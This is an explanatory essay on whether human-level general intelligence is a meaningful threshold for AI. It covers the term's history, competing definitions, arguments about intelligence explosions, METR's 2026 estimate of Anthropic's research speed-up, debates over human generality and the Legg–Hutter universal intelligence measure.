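# Is human-level general intelligence a useful threshold for judging AI?

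## What does "human-level general intelligence" mean?

Human-level general intelligence is the ability to do the whole range of cognitive tasks about as well as people do. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have pursued something like this since the field began, but they have never agreed on which tasks to include or which people to compare machines with. A machine with such broad ability is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Companies state AGI as their goal, forecasters predict when it will arrive, and at least one commercial contract reportedly depends on it. In each case, people treat human level as a threshold at which they expect something important to change.

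### How the idea got its name

The comparison of machines with people goes back to 1950, when the mathematician Alan Turing proposed his imitation game, in which a machine does well if its answers pass for a person's. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a study of how institutions could judge claims about AGI, Aguilera Briones (2026) interprets the game as a testable replacement for a question that nobody could answer, whether machines can think.

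The founders of AI in the 1950s wanted machines with the breadth of human ability. Marvin Minsky, a leading computer scientist of that generation, predicted in 1970 that machines would soon "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight", according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* Most of the field then settled for machines that did single tasks. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) gives two IBM machines as examples. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion but could do nothing else unless engineers reprogrammed it. Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 but wrongly answered a question about Chicago's airports that any American frequent flier could have answered. Engineers would have had to rebuild much of Watson to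 move it into insurance work, which Adams and colleagues compare to performing brain surgery on a person every time they change jobs.

Two people separately came up with a name for the broader ambition. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about future arms races, Mark Gubrud (1997) wrote of "advanced artificial general intelligence". He meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and can stand in for a human mind in nearly any phase of industry or war, from running a mine to planning a battle. Such systems did not have to copy the brain or be conscious. Gubrud also doubted that they would pause at human level, and expected them to evolve in unexpected forms, "bypassing human equivalence".

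The AI researchers who made the term popular did not know his paper. Ben Goertzel, in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book with the provisional title "Real AI", which he thought too controversial. Shane Legg, who had worked for Goertzel and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence" instead. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) dates the suggestion to 2001. Goertzel liked that the term echoed the "g factor", the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure, though he conceded that no real system will ever be totally general. In the book, *Artificial general intelligence* (2007), Goertzel and Pennachin presented the term as a name for a body of research.

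That origin explains some of the later confusion. In the Google DeepMind interview *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), Legg said he had been naming a field of study. People online soon began asking when AGI would arrive, so the name came to mean a kind of machine, though nobody had specified which kind. He said it was perhaps a mistake not to define the term at the start.

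Others tied human-level AI to employment. Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI, argued in 2005 that real human-level AI would imply that "most of the tasks that humans perform for pay could be automated". OpenAI's 2018 charter similarly describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as quoted in an overview of definitions by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems.

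The range of tasks included in definitions of AGI shrank over time. Minsky described a machine that could grease a car, and Gubrud described one that could run a mine. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions dropped the physical world once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later the ability to do whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. Much paid work can't be done that way, so definitions based on cognition and definitions based on employment no longer cover the same tasks.

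### Four ways of drawing the line

The most familiar definitions are based on the tasks humans can do. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, wants a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) presents this definition alongside several others. Task-based definitions are attractive because an examiner can list tasks and score a machine on each. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) identifies three drawbacks: the list never ends, the meaning of "comparable to a competent human" varies from task to task, and a large enough collection of narrow skills could come close to passing without having the quality the definition was meant to capture.

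Hendrycks and colleagues tried to make this approach more precise in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). Their standard is "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They leave out motor skills and touch, and they compare the machine with abilities that educated individuals often have, rather than with the pooled knowledge of all such individuals. This makes clear which kind of person the standard refers to, but many people would not meet it.

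Definitions based on paid work, such as the OpenAI charter's, vary in what they require. Surveys of AI experts use the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which Aguilera Briones describes as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The charter requires only "most" work and has no condition on cost, so a machine that did most jobs superbly at ten times the wage could satisfy it but would fail the survey definition. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft reportedly uses profit instead of ability, setting the threshold at more than $100 billion. Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, object that this disconnects the term from any claim about what a system can do or how it works. Profits also depend on prices and competitors, so a company could reach or miss the figure with the same machine.

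Researchers in another tradition focus on how fast a system learns. In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed measuring intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account what the system already knew, how much practice it had and how different the new tasks were from the old ones. Subasioglu and Subasioglu give the best reason for this approach. Nobody thinks a competent adult is unintelligent because she can't answer questions on a subject she has never encountered. A machine's score on a fixed test reflects both its ability and its exposure to the material. It may fail because it lacks the ability or because its training left the material out, and it may succeed because the answers were in its training data. Measuring learning is meant to separate ability from exposure, but it still relies on a comparison with humans. If AGI is a system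 that can learn whatever a person can, given a reasonable amount of experience, somebody has to decide how much experience is reasonable.

Legg's current definition is also task-based, but it sets the bar deliberately low. He told Google DeepMind's interviewer that "minimal AGI" is a machine that "can at least do the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do". A lower bar would admit machines that fail at things we expect of people, while a much higher one would require things that many people cannot do. Failing at a single ordinary cognitive task is still enough to disqualify a machine. Legg has also used a similar formula, "better than typical human performance" on virtually all such tasks. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry's claims, wrote in *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent* that this was a subtle redefinition that "dramatically moves the goal posts" from what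 the two men had discussed in public the year before.

These four definitions measure different things. Aguilera Briones tested one claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, against several families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Only the definitions based on task performance could support the claim. Those based on psychological profiles or learning did not, and the economic ones were inconclusive without data on whether machines were replacing labour. He wrote the claim for this test and did all the scoring himself, and the evidence is already old, so the individual results carry little weight today. The disagreement between the definitions matters more because they were applied to the same evidence, so better evidence about the machines would not by itself remove it. Much of the disagreement concerns details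 that the short definitions leave out: which humans, which tasks, and how much help and effort each side may use.

### Generality, likeness and superintelligence

Human-level general intelligence in the full sense requires both generality, the breadth of tasks a system can handle, and performance, how well it does each. The science journalist George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, contrasts the pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models (the text-predicting systems behind modern chatbots), which were barely articulate but general. Goertzel made the same distinction formally, separating generality of intelligence from degree of intelligence. People who care mostly about breadth can therefore announce AGI early. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig did so in 2023, arguing that language models could do things nobody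 had directly trained them to do.

Subasioglu and Subasioglu use "human-like" for thinking by processes comparable to ours and "human-level" for comparable attainment, and they point out that neither implies the other. A machine could match a person by very different means, or be organised like a person and perform badly. Which matters depends on the purpose. An employer who cares only that the accounts are right can ignore process, but a psychologist hoping to learn about human reasoning from the machine cannot. Subasioglu and Subasioglu want a definition based on internal organisation, because a list of achievements gives engineers no guidance about what to build.

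The third confusion is between AGI and superintelligence, which means machine ability well beyond the best humans, or beyond large organisations of humans, across most fields. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines AGI as roughly median human ability on most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as superhuman ability across virtually all of them. Legg places "full AGI" between the two, covering everything human minds have achieved, including new physical theories and symphonies. He admits that every definition of superintelligence he has tried had significant problems.

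In practice, the boundary is harder to keep than these definitions suggest. Current models already beat people at many tasks but lack breadth, so the first AGI will be superhuman at much of what it does, as *From AGI to ASI* notes. "Human-level" then sets a minimum for the machine's weakest abilities and doesn't mean that it resembles an average person in every ability. Gubrud recognized part of this in 1997, when he wrote that a computer that merely reproduced human intelligence would never tire, and that its owners could copy it without putting each copy through twenty years of schooling. Goertzel told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point", and he had expected from the start that machines would surpass it.

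### What people want the threshold for

An arbitrary point can still be useful if it marks something people need to know, as the freezing point of water does on a thermometer. Human-level general intelligence is meant to serve three purposes as a threshold.

Human-level general intelligence gives forecasters an event to date, but the dates depend partly on how they define it. Legg put the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50 per cent, with full AGI three to six years after that milestone, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. An older survey of experts, cited by Aguilera Briones, had a median date of 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Those dates are no longer current, but the 69-year gap is still instructive because a casual reader could take the two descriptions for the same event. Legg reports that people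 whose dates differ widely are often using different definitions, and that he sometimes agrees with what they expect to happen.

The threshold is also meant to predict economic change. METR, for its own purposes, reserves "AGI" for AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at expert level, including complex projects that last months. Large economic effects nearly follow from that definition, but not from the definition of minimal AGI. Legg says that minimal AGI need not revolutionise the world, since the typical person is no Mozart or Einstein, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their measure does not directly predict automation.

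Some people also use the threshold to settle questions about minds. Legg regards minimal AGI as a historical moment because machines would then belong, in some sense, "in a similar category to our intelligence". Agüera y Arcas finds that many people who say "AGI" are really asking whether a machine has a soul or is conscious. The people who named AGI did not intend the term to be used for that question. Gubrud excluded consciousness from his definition, and Goertzel avoided the older label "strong AI" partly because philosophers already used it for a thesis about when a machine really has a mind.

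A threshold fit for all three jobs has to pass three tests.

1. People can detect it. Observers with access to the machine should be able to agree, at the time or soon after, whether it has crossed. OpenAI's suggestion in September 2026 that its model Astra may amount to AGI is worth little as a dated event if competent judges cannot settle it.
2. Something important changes there. The change has to come at or near human level, and not spread itself evenly over the levels below and above. If each gain in ability brings a similar gain in output, a line at human level marks nothing in the economy, however exactly anyone can measure it.
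3. It falls in the same place for all three jobs. The machine that satisfies the forecaster should also be the one that transforms the economy and the one that bears on questions about minds. If these turn out to be different machines, years apart, a date for one of them is not a date for the others.

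## Why might reaching human level mark a real change?

People who treat human level as a threshold have given four main reasons. Three are claims that something in the world changes when a machine reaches that level, and the fourth is only that the label is convenient.

### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that can be explained. He takes the idea from computing. A pocket calculator performs a fixed set of operations, but a general-purpose computer can run any program, given enough time and memory, so a better computer adds only speed and storage. Deutsch thinks a mind likewise either has a fixed repertoire of explanations or can keep creating new ones without limit, with nothing in between. If he is right, a machine changes in kind when it gains this ability. Deutsch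 also holds that a schoolchild and a physicist both have the ability in full and differ only in what they know and care about, which would remove the need to choose which people to compare machines with.

Some writers on AI safety think a universally capable mind needs to be able to describe situations it has never met, and to plan with any such description straight away, without practising first. Suppose a woman who has forgotten everything about noughts and crosses is told the rules and given an hour to think before she plays a machine that moves at random. She will win easily, partly because she can work out from the rules that the centre square is valuable. By contrast, an animal that tries a new fruit learns what the fruit is and whether to eat it in the same bite. These writers think the animal could do nothing with a concept it had not learned through experience. They expect the ability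 to plan with new concepts to arrive all at once, because a planner can either take in any new concept or it can't.

Universality may be easy to achieve, however. A very simple device becomes a universal computer once it has a memory to read and write and a few rules for doing so. Engineers built such computers in the 1940s and have since combined them with planning programs in many ways. The theoretical extreme is AIXI, a mathematical agent that considers every computable model of its surroundings and chooses the action with the best expected result. Nobody can run AIXI, because it would need unlimited computation, and approximations to it have achieved far less than systems that learned from large amounts of data. Universality also concerns only what a machine can do eventually, so a universal explainer could still take centuries to learn a simple skill. For most purposes we care about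 how fast a system learns and how much it already knows, and both come in degrees.

Deutsch's answer is that a laptop can run any program, but nobody has written the program that creates explanations, so universal computation is only a precondition for the ability he means. This answers the objection that universality is too easy to achieve, but his threshold is still hard to locate. AI systems now produce new mathematics. *From AGI to ASI* lists several examples, including a proposed proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a problem about quantum computers, written in a form that software can check. Followers of Deutsch could disagree about whether this counts as creating an explanation or is skilful recombination by a system that still lacks the ability, and his definition does not provide a test to settle the matter.

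Even if we could test for universal explainers, that ability would be the wrong threshold for most of the purposes that human level is supposed to serve. A universal explainer could be worse than people at nearly every job for years while it learned, and a machine without the ability to explain universally might do most paid work well.

### The gap between apes and people

A chimpanzee's brain is roughly a third the volume of a human's, and the two lineages separated some six or seven million years ago, which is not long for evolution to build a new kind of organ. Yet humans have travelled to the Moon, while chimpanzees use simple tools such as sticks to fish for termites. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) both draw on this contrast. Since a fairly small change in brains enormously expanded what humans could do,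 a fairly small improvement in machines might do the same for AI.

One objection is that brains alone didn't produce human achievements. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and for nearly all of that time people with brains much like ours lived by hunting and gathering. Farming is about 12,000 years old and writing about 5,000. Differences in brain size therefore can't explain how people went from foraging to running space programmes. People pooled what they learned, first through speech and imitation and later in writing.

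An experiment by Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) supports this. They gave the same set of tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantity and cause, but they were far better at learning from a demonstration and at working out what another person intended. A species needs those skills to accumulate knowledge.

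Defenders of the argument can reply that chimpanzees raised in human homes don't pick up human culture, so something about the human brain must have made culture possible. A small improvement in copying, without any new faculty, could have had very large effects. Suppose each generation discovers one unit of knowledge and passes on a fixed share of everything it knows to the next. If the share is 90 per cent, the stock of knowledge levels off at 10 units. At 99 per cent it levels off at 100, and if nothing is lost it grows without limit.

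This is probably the best account of the gap, and it makes the comparison a poor guide to machines, which don't have to cross the threshold between apes and people the way our ancestors did. Language models learn from the written record, so they start with much of what people took thousands of generations to accumulate. Developers can also copy whatever one model has learned into any number of others without loss.

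Yudkowsky and Bostrom also expect machines to pass through the human range quickly, because they put the dullest person and Einstein almost side by side on a scale running from mice to minds far beyond ours. This is a reason to watch the years around human level closely, but it counts against treating human level as a threshold, since it gives no reason to expect anything special at the level itself.

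### Machines that do AI research

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". His machine was well above human level, but later writers argued that a machine as good as human AI researchers would be enough, since it could take over their work and the research would no longer be limited by how fast people can do it.

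Whether the loop speeds up depends on how much each doubling of AI capability speeds up research, and how much more research the next doubling takes. Suppose each doubling makes research 1.5 times faster and takes 1.2 times as much research as the one before. Each doubling then takes 0.8 times as long as the last, so if the first takes a year, infinitely many doublings would in theory take five years. If each doubling instead takes twice as much research as the last, progress slows down even though the machines keep getting better at research. *From AGI to ASI* calls the runaway case hyperbolic growth, and notes that in natural systems frictions usually flatten such a curve into an S-shape long before it becomes infinite. According to METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham's *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain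 acceleration. Neither quantity is defined by human ability, so the loop could start to run away while machines were still bad at many things people do, or it might never run away.

A company could run many copies of a machine that matches a human researcher, day and night, whereas a single copy would add only one researcher to a field that already has thousands. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that effective compute, which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year, so the number of copies a company could afford might grow at a similar rate. The important change therefore depends on the cost and number of the machines as well as on how good each one is.

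AI can also speed up research before it can do all of it, but the tasks left to people limit the speedup. If machines do 90 per cent of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, research as a whole goes at most ten times faster. At 99 per cent the limit is a hundred times, and it disappears only when no tasks are left to people. Defenders of the threshold can point to this limit, which is the best reason to expect something special when automation is complete. But complete automation of AI research is still a much narrower achievement than human-level general intelligence, because an AI researcher does not need most of the abilities people have. A machine might not even need all of a researcher's skills. If it had poor judgement about which experiments to run, it could partly compensate by running many more, provided it had the computing power.

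### What happened at Anthropic in 2026

*When AI builds itself*, a report by the AI company Anthropic, describes how much its Claude models contribute to its own research. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company warned that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it counts lines of code without measuring their quality. Thomas Kwa of METR used the figure to estimate the effect on research (Kwa 2026). He assumed that a line of code was worth as much as before, and under every standard economic model he applied, coding agents more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree with him, and the company as a whole does not become twice as fast when a researcher produces twice as much.

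In September Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. Claude does this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The index measures who does the work, which could change without progress getting any faster.

Anthropic's estimates of the pace were more cautious. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In September its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a document on the model's abilities and risks, still reported no sustained doubling. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the card's estimate as a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

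METR then published a much closer examination on 5 November. Its staff had worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and conducted about 15 interviews, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Their main public evidence was an index combining scores from many benchmarks, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.7 in its card for another model, Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased Anthropic models.

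METR's finding is now the best available estimate, replacing the more cautious figures from August and September. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI, with great uncertainty, so the finding does not show that AI alone doubled the pace. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80 per cent of the increase, Anthropic would have gone 1.2 times as fast as before without AI, and AI would have multiplied that by about 1.7. However, METR thought its interviews and surveys were consistent with AI causing a full doubling. It gave little weight to the most dramatic results, from informal polls in which staff using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* also reports that figure.

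There are several reasons for caution about the estimate:

- Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes the reply of Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check but said that the details could help others go faster.
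- The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and progress on those may be faster than progress on research that needs judgement.
- Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive than it was.
- The answer depends on where the analyst places the break in the trend. *Over eight months of progress in two* shows that an earlier Anthropic estimate came out at 1.86 or 4.28 depending on that choice.

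New techniques can also change a trend without AI systems helping with the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration in three of four measures of progress across the industry. The best explanation seemed to be the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Their trend was two to three times as steep as that of other models. But reasoning models first appeared in 2024, within METR's baseline period, so they don't easily explain a further change in late 2025. According to the translation of METR's text in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR had also thought beforehand that a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research tends to bring diminishing returns. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that the team still disagreed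 internally.

If METR is roughly right, a large change has come before AI reached human level, the threshold that was supposed to bring it. Staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting them, and McCandlish summarised METR's view that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. There may still be a further change when people are no longer needed. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident about this. A single doubling also does not show that each improvement will bring a larger one. *From AGI to ASI* suggests that a series of transformative changes may be more accurate than one step at human level.

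### A name for a distant destination

The last argument does not require anything to happen at human level. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has compared AGI to the Bay Area as the destination of a long drive. The name is clear enough from far away but vague up close. A driver leaving New York can set off without choosing between San Francisco and San Jose, because they are only about 50 miles apart and she has almost 3,000 miles to go. Once she reaches the suburbs, she needs a more specific destination to know which exit to take.

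Many sensible people have used the term "human-level" without defining it because a loose comparison with humans was enough for their purposes. When machines could play chess but not hold a conversation, the term distinguished a distant ambition from most researchers' work, and arguing over the exact boundary would have wasted time. The term still helps when talking to people who don't follow the field, who would get little from a list of separate capabilities.

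But when human-level AI was further off, it was not always clear what the term meant. In the older expert survey, the gap between high-level machine intelligence and the full automation of labour was longer than the wait for high-level machine intelligence itself. AGI is now closer, but on Legg's dates the gap between minimal and full AGI is still at least as long as the wait for minimal AGI. A forecaster who says only that AGI is near, without saying which kind, leaves out most of what a listener needs to know.

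## Is there a single human level to reach?

A forecaster who lists exactly which tasks a machine must do still has to say which people it must match. Google describes AGI as AI that is at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. Fletcher and Khan (2026) point out in *Pathways to AGI* that "humans" in such a definition could mean the best person at each task, a person picked at random, or an average over everybody. Some discussions compare the machine with all of humanity combined. These standards are far enough apart that a machine could meet one years before another.

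### Which humans?

The median adult sets the lowest bar. That bar is sensible for things nearly everyone practises, such as following a story or planning a shopping trip. It is hardly a test for specialised work, because the median adult can't read an X-ray, and even a poor translation app is already better than she is at translating Finnish into Korean. A commenter on the online essay *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* suggested the median person after a month's training, which in chess would mean a rating of about 1000. A month is enough to learn passable chess but not medicine. If we allow as much training as each task usually takes, the standard becomes the trained professional.

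That standard matters most to employers. In *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading*, Togelius (2025) thinks the most defensible version of AGI is a system that does about 90 per cent of economically important tasks, excluding physical ones, as well and as cheaply as an average professional. He still rejects it, because the list of important tasks depends on the technology of the day. Highly trained monks once copied manuscripts by hand, and people once earned a living from typesetting. Togelius argues that the definition, taken literally, implies we have already reached AGI several times. He admits that a list fixed in January 2025 would avoid this, but objects that AGI would then mean something else a year later. This is less of a problem than he suggests, because a forecaster can keep using the 2025 list as long as she doesn't claim that a system meeting it could do the jobs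 of 2040.

A much higher bar is the best expert in each field. The essay argues that "anything a human can do" sounds like ordinary ability but actually requires genius, so nearly every human would fail. Suppose we give three people the same three tasks and score them out of 100 (the numbers are invented):

| | Proving theorems | Diagnosing rashes | Interpreting speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematician | 90 | 20 | 30 |
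| Dermatologist | 25 | 90 | 20 |
| Interpreter | 10 | 30 | 90 |
| Best score on each task | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Median score on each task | 25 | 30 | 30 |

To be as good as any human at each task, a machine has to score 90 on all three, which none of the three people does. The mathematician has the highest average, at about 47. A machine that scored 85 on everything would be far more capable overall than any of them, yet it would fall short of the standard on every task. Nobody's scores match the median row either. A machine that scored 40 on everything would beat the median on all three tasks, but each person would still be much better at her own job. The gap between the best scores and any one person's scores widens with more people and more tasks, because adding people can raise the best score on a task but can't lower it, and no one has time to master every task.

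Another commenter disagreed with the essay, arguing that any definition that includes most humans is a bad one because humanity's most interesting achievements depend on abilities that most people lack. That is a good reason to use the expert standard when asking whether machines will produce new science, but not when asking whether a machine can reason about unfamiliar problems at all, since ordinary people do that every day.

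The comparison also depends on what tools people may use, since a person can do much more with a calculator and a library than without them. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, includes tools, schooling and culture among the ways people differ, and concludes that "human-level" is a sociological comparison and cannot serve as a definition.

### Are people specialists?

Some researchers think the comparison has a deeper flaw, that human intelligence isn't general. The best known is Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, who called AGI a misnomer because human intelligence is "quite specialized" in a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, which he co-wrote, argues that evolution made us good at whatever our survival required. Walking therefore feels easy to us and chess feels hard, although chess is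 much easier for computers. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player in history, but he is good only compared with other people, and it isn't particularly hard to write a program that plays far better.

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) offers more telling evidence by comparing two nearly identical tasks. People quickly find a close-to-shortest route through a small number of points, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than the simple rule of going to the farthest point each time. Our ancestors had reason to look for short routes but not long ones. People are also very good at fitting shapes together in two dimensions, much worse in three, and effectively unable to do it in four.

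We rarely notice such limits. Chollet observes that intelligence tests include only tasks people can do. Cultures also differ over which abilities count as intelligent. Togelius adds that we have built a world in which we mostly face problems we can handle. People who do well on one intelligence test tend to do well on others, which psychologists attribute to a general factor. Chollet expects that scores for running, swimming and sit-ups would also go together, but that would not mean a fit person could survive on Venus.

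His comparison also supports the opposing view. Human bodies evolved for running in the East African savanna, but people also use them to climb Everest and play basketball. Human minds likewise do algebra and play the piano, which no ancestor needed to do. This suggests that human ability is limited but extends far beyond the tasks that shaped it.

### The No Free Lunch theorem

LeCun and his co-authors also appeal to a mathematical result, the No Free Lunch theorem for learning. According to the theorem, every learning method has the same expected error on cases it has not seen, if we average over all possible problems and weight them equally.

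Suppose a learner has seen the labels of some items, each either 0 or 1, and has to predict the labels of three more. There are eight ways to label those three. If all eight are equally likely, each item is a 0 in four of them and a 1 in the other four, so any set of predictions gets 1.5 right on average, whatever labels the learner has already seen. A method that does better on some of the eight must do worse on others.

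LeCun and his co-authors conclude that no system could be good at everything computable, and that definitions of AGI that require this are not feasible. They add that a system with finite energy would have almost none for each task if it spread that energy over infinitely many tasks.

The theorem depends on giving every problem equal weight. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) points out that this implies that what a learner has seen is no evidence about what it has not seen. A million sunrises, for example, would be no evidence that the sun will rise tomorrow. Our world has regular laws, so a learner that expects regularity will usually do better than one that doesn't. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) explains that whether the theorem matters in practice therefore depends on which problems arise and how well they suit the learner's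 assumptions. Chollet agrees that the problems relevant to our universe are not drawn uniformly from all possible problems, even though he thinks people are highly specialised.

The theorem also doesn't measure how general people are. Averaged over all possible problems, a physicist does no better than someone tossing a coin, and neither would any superintelligence. The theorem shows that every learner needs assumptions, but not how much of the real world human assumptions fit. The argument about energy has a similar gap, because tasks overlap. Learning to read, for example, makes a person better at law, medicine and cookery. LeCun and his co-authors accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share a structure, though it can do harm when they compete.

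Majumdar reaches a related conclusion without the equal weights. He defines AGI relative to a family of tasks, how often each task comes up, a measure of performance and a budget of resources. He then proves that the same machine can be AGI for one mix of tasks and not for another. For example, a machine that does one task well and another badly could qualify in a world that contains only the first task, but not in a world that contains only the second. The proof is sound, but it applies to any skill. Governments issue driving licences even though a driver who is safe in a Norwegian village may be dangerous in central Cairo.

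Majumdar also claims that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can make a machine no longer count as AGI. His proof does not support this, because it needs a change larger than the failure rate the definition allows. If the definition allows failure on 5 per cent of tasks, a machine that never failed on the original mix would still meet the requirement for breadth after 4 per cent of the mix changed. He calls AGI timelines "category errors" when they don't specify the tasks, but forecasters can specify them.

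### LeCun against Hassabis

In December 2025, Yann LeCun and Deepmind CEO Hassabis argued publicly about whether human intelligence is general. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS" and Deepmind CEO Hassabis fires back publicly*, LeCun said on a podcast that our sense of being general was "simply an illusion". He gave the example of chess, saying "we suck" at it because we lack the memory to explore enough possible moves.

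Demis Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but argued that the brain's architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also found it more remarkable that people had invented chess, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering, than that they played it imperfectly. Elon Musk sided with Hassabis. LeCun and his co-authors later answered that even if brains can compute anything in principle, people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

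Much of this disagreement is about what counts as being able to do something. Suppose a chess program examines 100 million positions before it moves. A person with pencil and paper could examine the same positions, but at one a minute she would need 190 years. She is able to do this by Hassabis's definition but not by LeCun's. Neither definition gives a useful threshold, because even a laptop is general under Hassabis's, and generality comes in degrees under LeCun's.

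Hassabis's point about inventing chess is better because it concerns what people have actually done. It is evidence that human ability is broad, but not that it is unlimited. LeCun's criticism applies mainly to the word "general". A machine could match people at what they do, whether or not that counts as general intelligence.

### A measure that leaves people out

"Universal intelligence" is a term with a precise meaning. Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed a score for any agent, human or machine, that does not use people as a standard:

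Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, meaning any rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all computable environments in which the rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
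- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about a millionth.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter gave simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next, but an examiner would mark that wrong. The weights also avoid the problem posed by the No Free Lunch theorem, because a learner that looks for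 simple patterns scores higher than one that doesn't.

Deep Blue would score very low because it could only play chess, which takes a fairly long program to describe and so has little weight. A crude learner that kept a table of which actions had worked would score higher.

Nobody can compute the score exactly, because nobody can compute K. To know that a program is the shortest, we would have to rule out every shorter one. Some of those run for a very long time without producing an answer, and there can be no general method for determining which will eventually stop. An examiner could instead test the agent on a random sample of environments. Legg and Veness (2011) attempted a practical approximation in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

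The score still depends on human choices. The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, and a difference of 20 bits changes an environment's weight about a millionfold. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a different language could change which of two agents scored higher, though they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines if the language was simple. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports testing agents in a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights. Weighting environments by simplicity also poorly reflects what we care about, since a hospital would count for almost nothing next to a trivial guessing game.

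Legg and Hutter did not know how well people would score under their formula. Much of the brain is specialised for information from human senses, so they wondered whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms. Each person would have a slightly different score, and the formula has no threshold at any of these scores.

### Learning efficiency and the case for the human standard

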